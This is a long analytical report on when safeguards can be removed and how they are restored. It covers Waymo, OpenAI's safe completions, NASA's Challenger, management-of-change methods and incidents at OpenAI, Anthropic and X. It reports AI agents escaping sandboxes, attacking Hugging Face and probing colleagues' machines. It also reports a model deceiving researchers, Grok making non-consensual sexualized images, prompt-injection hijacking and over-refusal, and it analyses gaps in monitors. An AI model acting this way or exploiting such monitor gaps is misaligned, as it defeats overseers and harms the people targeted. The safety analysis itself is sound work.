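Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, is the best-documented case of a company using evidence to support removing a major safeguard, the trained person behind the wheel.

Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) describes what the company knew when it opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix that October. In 2019 its cars had driven 6.1 million miles in Arizona with an operator on board. When an operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and counted how often the car would have hit something. This compares safety with and without the operator, but it depends on how well the simulation predicts other road users' behavior.

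The company also removed operators in steps. Waymo (2020) reports that earlier that year 5–10% of its rides had no driver, and only early users who had signed confidentiality agreements could take these rides. By the end of September it had driven 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. It set performance criteria for each new step and had an internal safety board.

Those miles could show very little about serious crashes. At the rate Waymo now uses for human drivers in Phoenix, people would have about 0.6 crashes with a serious injury in 6.1 million miles, and fewer than 0.01 in 65,000 miles. The decision had to rest on the simulations, tests of particular hazards and staged trials, because the crash statistics would come later.

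*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four counties at the same times of day and week. The study uses Waymo's data and covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study after peer review.

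| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77–88% lower |
| Airbag deployed | 86% lower | 80–93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78–100% lower |

Matching the hours matters because Waymo's cars drive unusually often at night, when people crash more. People who drove at the same times and places as Waymo's cars would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average human crash rate.

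An overall improvement could still hide a new kind of crash that a person would have avoided. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), divided crashes from 56.7 million miles of driving into 11 types and found no statistically significant increase in any of them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read individual crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and an increase of 4% in Austin,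 where there were few crashes.

Teoh and colleagues point out several limits. Judging the reports was subjective. Nearly half of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they counted involved an empty car, so fewer people could be hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so doing better than that average does not make a car "safe". The results may not apply to other companies or new cities.

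The studies are also limited as evidence for an exemption claim because they compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, whereas the safeguard it removed was a trained operator supervising the software. The closest comparison would be between Waymo's crash rates with and without an operator, but outsiders cannot make it because Waymo publishes mileage only for cars without one. The studies show that the driverless service is safer than ordinary driving, but not how many more crashes an operator would prevent.

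Human drivers also do things that crash rates don't measure. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the US road safety regulator told the industry of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews. It also reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. A car that blocks an ambulance could cause a death without injuring anyone in a crash. Waymo has kept one human substitute for the driver in such situations, a remote staff that can help when the car sends a request.

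According to *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo compares its cars' driving in each new city with an established baseline and adjusts the software where needed, rather than treating success in one city as proof for the next. In July 2026, Waymo announced driverless operations in four more cities, at first for employees only (*From the road*, 2026).

### OpenAI's safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced part of a content filter that it had trained into its models. Earlier models had learned to decide whether a request looked harmful and then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, found that this made the models' responses depend too much on how a request was worded. For example, o3 answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same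 information.

The new method judges the answer instead. During training, the model's reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model can still score well by giving general information or suggesting a safe alternative. It continues to refuse people who say they intend to do harm.

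OpenAI argued at the time that strict refusal had suited early models, but that newer reasoning models could handle requests with more nuance. It tested this claim on two pairs of models. In the first pair, only the safety training differed. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, was closer to real use but also differed in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times, and an AI model graded the answers. People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal or dangerous activities, without knowing which model had written each one.

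| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Matched pair: judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5: answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5: judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence for the claim than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because some of GPT-5's advantage could come from its being a stronger model. In the matched pair, the new training made answers much more helpful with no overall loss of safety. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the model with the new training matched the other on safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

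Yuan and colleagues also graded how much harm the unsafe answers could do, which a count of failures doesn't measure. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% for o3.

In the matched pair, the new training did slightly worse on one group of prompts, openly malicious requests for help with illegal or dangerous activities. OpenAI argues that the extra failures were probably less severe. It does not report setting a limit beforehand on how much worse any group could get, so readers have to decide whether the loss was acceptable. The prompts came from existing ChatGPT traffic, so the results do not show how well the new method would resist attackers who had studied it.

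Developers can get part of the benefit without changing what a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals. Adding them would not help with the fireworks question, which o3 answered because it looked harmless.

### Harms too rare to count

For some harms, even one failure in a million is too many. If a model gives one person effective help with a biological weapon, its record on other requests hardly matters. A developer cannot run enough trials to rule out such a rare failure, so the evidence has to include more than a count of failures in trials.

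Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles (a round figure for illustration), Waymo would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show, by the rule of three, that it was no worse. It had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, nearly six years after it opened the service in Phoenix.

Waymo therefore prepares a safety case before release to decide whether a new version is safe enough. It breaks down the possible hazards, sets a standard for each and collects evidence that the system meets it. Crash data later show whether that reasoning was sound. Some of the evidence comes from re-creating rare events. In simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the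 other driver.

Developers can also count a milder event that has the same cause as the severe one. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, and an agent's attempts to get out of its sandbox should be more common than successful escapes. This works only if the causes are the same. Fewer minor parking accidents, for example, would be weak evidence of fewer deaths in high-speed crashes.

Another method is to test each step on the path to harm separately. Suppose harm requires two safeguards to fail. If the first lets through at most one dangerous request in 1,000, and the second misses at most one in 1,000 of those, then at most one in a million gets past both. Establishing each bound takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of the 3 million needed to test the one-in-a-million bound directly. The confidence that both bounds hold may be only 90%, however. Trials of the second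 safeguard must also use requests that got past the first, and a test of the first without failures produces none. Red-teamers would have to find thousands of such requests, different enough to count as separate trials.

For misuse, the strongest evidence of safety is often that the model cannot do the dangerous task at all (an inability argument), because this doesn't depend on how many requests the developer tested. Murphy and colleagues recommend testing models both before and after developers add refusals, and assuming in risk assessments that the refusals will fail.

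To justify removing a safeguard against a rare and severe harm, the developer should be able to explain why the harm will not happen without it, and show that capable people tried and failed to prove the explanation wrong. Something else should also limit the damage if they missed a flaw. Clean trials can support such an explanation but cannot replace it. A developer with only a clean test run should keep the safeguard, as Uber did with Volvo's braking system after the Tempe crash.

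## Looking for signs of failure before approving a removal

Tests are only one source of evidence that removing a safeguard will go wrong. Before anyone runs a test, employees may already have objected, or a similar system may have failed at another company. Such warnings look obvious after an accident, which makes it hard to judge what a careful person could have recognized beforehand.

### Hindsight bias

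Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, an error called hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

In the first, students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that one of these outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Students who read no result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%.

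The experiment included 24 comparisons of this kind, covering several events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

In the second experiment, students were asked to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, which is what an accident investigator has to do. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

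Attempts to replicate the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other settings, including medical diagnoses and labor disputes, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on those experiments alone. Telling people about the bias does little to remove it.

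A reviewer should therefore count a warning only if someone recorded it before the failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety contractor at OpenAI, told Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure." Her remark doesn't count, however well founded it is, because OpenAI's agents had already broken out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. A warning that does count came that April, when Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorized access during internal use. The company discovered this when the model emailed a researcher.

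The rule excludes some real warnings that people gave only in conversation. This drawback is a good reason for developers to ask for objections in writing.

### What people knew beforehand

The table applies the rule to the main cases so far. It also includes GPT-6.1 Astra, whose launch OpenAI held back, for comparison.

| Case | Type of warning | What it was | When it was on record |
|---|---|---|---|
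| Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler | Earlier incident | The Hamilton overdose and advice to add an independent turntable check | Before |
| Uber crash | Published research | People are poor at monitoring automated systems | Before |
| Bing's chatbot | Earlier incident | A user's complaint during a trial | Before |
| GPT-4o update | Staff objection | Expert testers' unease | OpenAI described it afterwards |
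| GPT-4o update | Published research | User approval can reward agreeable answers | Before |
| GPT-4.1 | None found | Outsiders reported weaknesses only after release | Not applicable |
| Grok's extremist posts | Earlier incident | Microsoft's Tay, and two bad edits to Grok's instructions | Before |
| Replit's database | Earlier incident | Another agent made a user's computer unusable in 2024 | Before |
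| Comet browser | Published research | Hidden instructions can hijack an agent | Before |
| Grok's edited photographs | Staff objection | Safety teams' warnings to management | Former staff described them afterwards |
| OpenAI's July 2026 tests | Earlier incident | Agents' message board and unauthorized internet access | OpenAI described the alerts afterwards |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | None found | Nobody had noticed the open connection | Not applicable |
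| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed test | The model ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers | Before the planned launch |

Three of these warnings come from research and reports that Ezell and colleagues collected. They cite 2023 and 2024 work on how user feedback can encourage sycophancy, and the 2024 incident in which an agent damaged its user's machine. They also describe how red-teamers used a malicious email to extract private data from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent, exploiting a weakness closely related to the one Brave found in Comet.

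How specific a warning was matters more than its type. Research on sycophancy gave OpenAI reason to be careful with users' ratings, but could not show that this update had gone too far. The August 2025 letter that predicted the deepfakes was the clearest warning about Grok's image tools, but it doesn't fit any of the table's types because it came from outside groups.

Only one entry is a failed test, and OpenAI held back the model in that case. One case is too few to show that developers usually act on failed tests.

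The table also can't show how often similar warnings came before launches that went well. Suppose 5% of launches go badly, and testers feel uneasy before 80% of the bad launches and 40% of the good ones. When testers are uneasy, the chance of a bad launch is then about 10%. That increase is a good reason to spend another day testing, but only a weak reason to cancel. A developer can learn its own figures only by recording objections before every launch, including the ones that go well.

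A lack of reported failures can also mean that nobody was looking for them. For example, Anthropic had turned off the monitoring that might have revealed its models' access to the internet.

### Why people stop reacting to warnings

People take a warning less seriously if they see it repeatedly and nothing terrible happens. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process after studying the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

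Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

Vaughan found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its procedure for making decisions, though she had been looking for an organization that broke its own rules and NASA had seemed to be one. When hot gas damaged an O-ring, engineers found the cause and made a repair, and the shuttle flew again. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to accept the damage.

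In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Reviewers judged each flight against the previous ones, so the amount of damage that seemed acceptable grew without anyone deciding to take a much larger risk. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quoted and discussed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argued that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and let it trigger important actions, even though the models don't consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. Since this usually goes well, the companies gradually drop human oversight, mistaking "the absence of a successful attack"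 for good security.

The argument about attacks is sound, because a year without incidents is weak evidence of safety if few people tried to attack the system. But the theory of normalization of deviance describes gradual drift, and many exemption claims are single decisions. OpenAI decided once that GPT-4.1 did not need a system card and gave a reason. Uber cut the number of operators per car within two months. Calling these decisions normalization of deviance would add little to checking the reasons for them.

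OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 fit better, because staff had seen agents evade restrictions, fixed the known weaknesses and carried on. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them". NASA's engineers had treated O-ring damage in much the same way. The fit is imperfect, though, because OpenAI says its leaders had not knowingly accepted the earlier behavior.

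Drift can also happen through a series of explicit decisions. According to Retro Report, NASA formally waived its O-ring requirements several times instead of stopping to redesign the joint. Someone could have reviewed each waiver, but the drift came from granting several in a row. A reviewer should therefore compare a proposed removal with the original standard as well as with the last exemption. Reviewers can do this for severe risks at Google, because its alert thresholds don't change when it skips a test.

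Knowing about the pattern does not prevent it. Vaughan's book had been out for seven years when NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to damage from falling foam. Columbia Magazine notes that the investigation's findings were similar to those on Challenger. Developers need procedures that require someone to look again for signs of failure, and older fields of engineering and management have several.

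### Management of change

Chemical plants in the United States must have a written procedure for approving changes. The rule comes from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and covers processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. It applies to changes in chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, but not to "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. Before making a change, the employer has to address five points:

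1. The technical basis for the change
2. Its effect on safety and health
3. Any changes to operating procedures
4. How long the change will last
5. Who must authorize it

The employer must then train the affected workers and update its records. Larger changes also require a safety review before the process restarts, to confirm that the equipment matches its design and that the new procedures and training are in place.

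An AI developer could use the same procedure. In an invented example, a company's coding agent runs in a sandbox with no network connection. The product team wants to give the agent network access so that it can install software. The team argues that the block is no longer needed because the new model has learned to resist prompt injection.

| Requirement | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | The new model obeyed 2 of 1,000 hidden instructions in tests, and the old one obeyed 60. A third of tasks need outside software. |
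| Effect on safety | The block also prevents data theft and accidental visits to malicious sites, which the tests did not cover. |
| Operating procedures | The agent may download approved packages but may not upload anything. Any other connection raises an alert, and the on-call engineer stops the run before investigating. |
| Duration | The connection closes after 30 days unless someone renews the approval. |
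| Authorization | The head of security decides, and does not report to the product team. |
| Training and records | On-call engineers practice stopping a run, and the team updates its description of the sandbox. |
| Check before starting | Someone inside the sandbox tries to upload a file and reach an unapproved site. |

The product team asked to remove the block but got a narrower exemption, because the second entry required the team to consider what the block did besides stopping prompt injection.

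Companies can bypass the procedure by deciding that something is not a change. *Management of Change* (2001), a US Chemical Safety Board bulletin, describes a fire at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998. A storm cut the power, leaving hot, tarry oil in a partly filled drum. The outside felt cool to the supervisor and operators, and the sensors read 230°F instead of the usual 800°F. When they opened the drum about a day and a half after the power failed, oil from its hot core burst into flames and killed six people.

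Nobody had altered any equipment, so the situation may not have seemed to need a formal review. The Board concluded that a team with the right expertise could have avoided the accident. That judgment was made in hindsight, but the company had one warning beforehand. In 1996 an internal investigation recommended written procedures for partly filled drums, and the company never finished them.

AI developers can similarly mistake an update that OpenAI considers "fairly subtle" for a replacement in kind, or a test that runs without production safeguards for routine work. They should count both the update and the test as changes.

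The evidence on how well the method works comes mostly from its failures. *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (Piong, Chin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 630 accidents from 1990 to 2015. Of the 1,633 causes it recorded, 149 (9.1%) were failures to manage change, and it found no decline over the period. If each came from a different accident, such failures played a part in about 24% of the accidents. Common problems were too little management involvement, inadequate procedures and poor risk assessment.

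Management of change ranked lower in a smaller American study, *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021). It was not among the nine most significant factors in the 79 incidents examined. But it was among the five parts of the OSHA rule that inspectors most often cited chemical companies for violating.

Neither study measures how many accidents the method prevented. They show that companies often carry it out badly, so a completed form is poor evidence of a careful review.

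### Hazard analysis with STPA

The second line of the company's record asks about safety but doesn't explain how to find the hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for doing so. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the standard account of the Therac-25, developed it for accidents in which the parts may all work as designed but nobody controls the whole system adequately. It has four steps:

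1. **Define the losses.** Name the harms to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. In the invented example, one loss is that a customer's code leaves the company.
2. **Draw the control structure.** Show which people and programs control others, and what information they get back. Here the on-call engineer can stop the agent, but relies on alerts to know when.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** An action can be missing when needed, harmful when taken, badly timed, or wrong in length. The engineer might stop the agent only after it has sent the code.
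4. **Explain how each could happen.** The alert may go to a team that thinks odd traffic is normal, or the agent may send the code through the approved package service, where nobody looks for it.

The company could turn each explanation into a requirement. For example, it could have the package service reject uploads and give the engineer a time limit for stopping a run.

STPA suits AI agents because it covers the people and services around a model as well as the model itself, but it depends on someone drawing the right diagram. A team that assumed its agents worked separately, as OpenAI did, might leave out the connection that let them share discoveries.

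The evidence for STPA comes mainly from case studies and comparisons that count how many hazards different methods find. A longer list is useful if it includes a serious hazard the team would have missed, but the count doesn't show whether it does, or whether the analysis prevented any accidents.

### The pre-mortem

Both methods ask people to find faults in a plan that their colleagues may badly want to carry out. A pre-mortem makes this easier by having the team assume that the plan has already failed. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the procedure as the psychologist Gary Klein described it in 2007:

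1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that it has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, working alone.
4. Everyone reads out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the group has heard them all.
5. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

For the coding agent, the leader might ask the team to imagine that six months have passed and a customer's code has appeared on a public website. An engineer who would hesitate to call the plan unsafe can then explain, without seeming disloyal, how this could have happened.

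Supporters often exaggerate the results of a 1989 experiment. Collins points out that people who imagined an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the experiment didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein based his 30% figure on this experiment, but wrote that the exercise improves people's ability to "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes.

A 2016 experiment that Collins also describes gives better support. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, found that the pre-mortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed did. The pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting serious risks that planners had missed in the real project behind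 the exercise.

A pre-mortem also makes people less confident in a plan. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found this in *Premortem* with 53 students evaluating a response to a security breach. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups lowered their confidence no more than individuals did, so someone reviewing a removal alone could still benefit from the exercise.

Lower confidence is useful only if it leads people to improve the plan. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people, who made predictions about sports or set themselves goals. The pre-mortem reduced overconfidence, but it led people to blame their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

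Most of these participants were judging their own prospects, so a team of engineers might behave differently. But a team learns little if it blames every imagined failure on "a very clever attacker". The leader can ask for each reason to include something the company could change before launch, and enter the best reasons in the management-of-change record.

### Who can require this work

A developer in a hurry can skip all three methods unless somebody has the power to require them. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a review in advance. Under it, very large online platforms must assess their risks every year and before they introduce functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

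X is one of these platforms. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" on the grounds that X had it under control. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The European Commission is investigating, and Vergnolle wants it to make clear that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their assessments.

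The American state laws that Booth describes apply directly to AI developers, but their reporting rules take effect after something has gone wrong. According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

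A high reporting threshold spares regulators many minor reports, but lesser incidents were the most common type of warning in the table, and few of them would have met the threshold. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, told Booth that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the July attack, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

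SB 53 also requires large developers, even before any incident, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. This is why the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the wording of OpenAI's own policy. The law still leaves developers largely free to rewrite their frameworks.

Some frameworks state in advance when the company may lower its standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

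Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause, which allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had already created the danger and Anthropic would add little to it. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its commitment to pause training, citing less careful rivals.

Both companies have a point, since a promise that only one developer keeps may do little to reduce total risk. But critics of such clauses object that each company's release becomes the next company's excuse. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because several developers can each add a small risk and together add a large one. Comparing safeguards with a rival's latest release also lets the standard drift, as it did at NASA.

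A reviewer should note which version of the framework applied when the team first proposed the removal, and assess the proposal against that version. If the company changed the relevant rule while the proposal was under discussion, that change needs its own review.

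## Restoring a safeguard after a failure

When a system causes harm that a missing safeguard would have limited, the developer was wrong to claim that the system didn't need it. The developer then has to act quickly, often while people are still using the system, and the fastest response seldom restores the missing protection.

### Ways to respond

| Response | What it does | What it can leave undone |
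|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the system or the test | The fault is still there at the restart |
| Roll back | Returns users to an earlier version | The process that approved the bad version has not changed |
| Restrict access | Limits who can use the system, or what it can do | People who keep their access can still cause the harm |
| Patch | Repairs the fault behind this failure | Other faults can lead to the same harm |
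| Rebuild | Replaces part of the system or retrains the model | Nobody has tested the new version in use |

Developers often combine these, as OpenAI did when it patched GPT-4o's instructions and then rolled the model back.

Different people should decide when to stop a system and when to restart it. An unnecessary stop usually wastes some computing time or interrupts service for a few hours, whereas a late one can allow irreversible harm. The engineer on call should therefore be able to stop a system without approval if they suspect a problem. A restart can wait for approval from someone who is not responsible for the project's deadline. In August 2026 OpenAI announced clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but did not name those people.

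Its Preparedness Framework is more specific about safeguards for release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The leaders who make the final decision are therefore also responsible for the launch schedule. Outsiders can sometimes force a stop, as the US government did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June.

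A reviewer asked to approve a restart should look for five things:

1. **The cause.** Engineers can reproduce the failure. AECL could not when it modified a switch on the Therac-25, and patients went on receiving overdoses.
2. **A replay.** The old failure no longer happens under the original conditions.
3. **A fresh attack.** Capable people or models have looked for other routes to the same harm, with enough time to find them.
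4. **A drill.** Someone has triggered the alarm on purpose and confirmed that the system stopped.
5. **A second opinion.** Someone outside the project has seen the evidence before the restart.

Replays are easy to run, but they cover only failures the developer already knows about, and someone has to judge the results. When OpenAI replayed its long-running model's failures, it rated some misses as minor. In one of these, the model explored other live machines and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees, "without a good reason to do so". Those attempts failed, but another reviewer might have rated the incident differently.

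Written rules can also require too little. OpenAI has promised to halt development of a model that reaches its Critical level until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would be strong enough (Fortune, 2026). Read literally, this lets work resume once the standards are written, before anyone has shown that the safeguards meet them.

### Why repairing a fault is not enough

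OpenAI's July 2026 restart failed within about a day because its repairs closed only the known escape routes, and the monitoring that could have caught an escape by any route was still missing.

Suppose a sandbox has 20 weaknesses, and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each one during a test. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Repairing one weakness lowers that only to about 86%. If the developer instead leaves all 20 in place but adds a monitor that catches four escapes in five, the chance of an unnoticed escape falls to about 18%.

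After July, OpenAI cut the number of connections that models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for measurement, record-keeping and checking logins. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Bloomberg, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them that allowed some limited form of internet access.

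A repair can be enough if it removes the hazard, for example by separating test data from live data. A reviewer can test for this by asking whether the repair would also have stopped a different failure that did the same harm.

The monitor in the example also helps only if somebody responds to it. It limits how long an escape lasts but doesn't make one less likely, so a developer needs to repair the known weaknesses as well.

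### Grok's image tools

At launch, Grok's image generator did not offer "Spicy" edits of real photos, and X needed to restore a similar limit everywhere people could use the tool.

It first limited access, so that from 8 January only paying subscribers could ask the Grok account on X for pictures. This reduced the number of users and gave X payment details that might help identify an abuser. But subscribers could still make the same images, and people could still use Grok's separate app and website without paying.

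On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. The new policy was much closer to the original limit because it removed the harmful function, but the main block applied to the Grok account on X.

Journalists and researchers soon found ways around it. The *Guardian* reported that its journalists had used the separate app to turn photos of clothed women into sexualized videos and had posted them on X. Bouchaud, who had earlier counted Grok's images for AI Forensics, told *Wired* that Grok's website could still produce realistic nudity.

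In a more systematic test, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. Reuters also found that the public Grok account was producing fewer such pictures, so the restriction seems to have worked on the account it covered. These tests date from the first few weeks and do not show how Grok behaves now.

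Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Among other things, it investigated whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service (Ofcom, 2026). UK law requires such an update, so a platform that removes a safeguard may have to assess the consequences first. On 15 January Ofcom welcomed X's new restrictions but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong.

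Ofcom also planned to test the product directly. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* describes a plan for Ofcom's researchers to do this in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls. Such a test would give stronger evidence than asking X whether its restrictions work. But in a February update, Ofcom said that the law covers AI chatbots only in part, and that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, where outsiders had found the clearest gaps.

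Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, now concentrates on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X under certain conditions, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed it when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside its assessment of whether X had met its duties to protect children, without reaching a decision.

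Nine months into the case, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had made no finding on whether X broke the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X did, it must publish a provisional notice and let X respond before making a final decision. It could then require X to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

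The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service. That investigation was still open when Vergnolle reviewed X's risk reports. X chose its restrictions before either investigation had produced a ruling, so it decided for itself how much protection to restore.

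### OpenAI's research controls

OpenAI restored protections for systems that the public could not use. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller tests.

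The most important change was to the monitoring rule. Before July, OpenAI chose what to monitor by how risky it thought each kind of work was, which left out the hacking tests. Since August, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its stronger Astra models, the rule covers every use with tools. A team can no longer avoid monitoring by describing its test as isolated. The rule still depends on someone correctly judging a new model's capability.

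OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

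The second half of this rule reverses the burden of proof, so staff now need a reason to let a suspicious run continue. In June, they had decided that a suspicious run did not need to stop. Even if everyone follows the rule, an agent could keep running for about an hour after the monitors first detect it, and these agents work fast enough to do a lot in that time.

The new controls faced a real test on 20 September, when a research model in an isolated training environment found an indirect route to the internet and used it to ask a public chatbot for help with its task. According to *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were then unsure whether it should have stopped, and someone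 halted it about two and a half hours after the alert.

The restored monitor therefore worked, but the response to its alert failed. If the alert was one of the most severe, staff missed the 30-minute limit by about two hours. A drill might have exposed both the broken automatic stop and the confusion about what to do without it.

The monitoring had gaps too. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found other requests to the internet that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. If a model learned nothing useful, the monitor sometimes treated that as evidence that the model had failed to get online. A separate detector for unusual traffic was set to ignore the environment where the run took place, and the published account doesn't explain this exemption.

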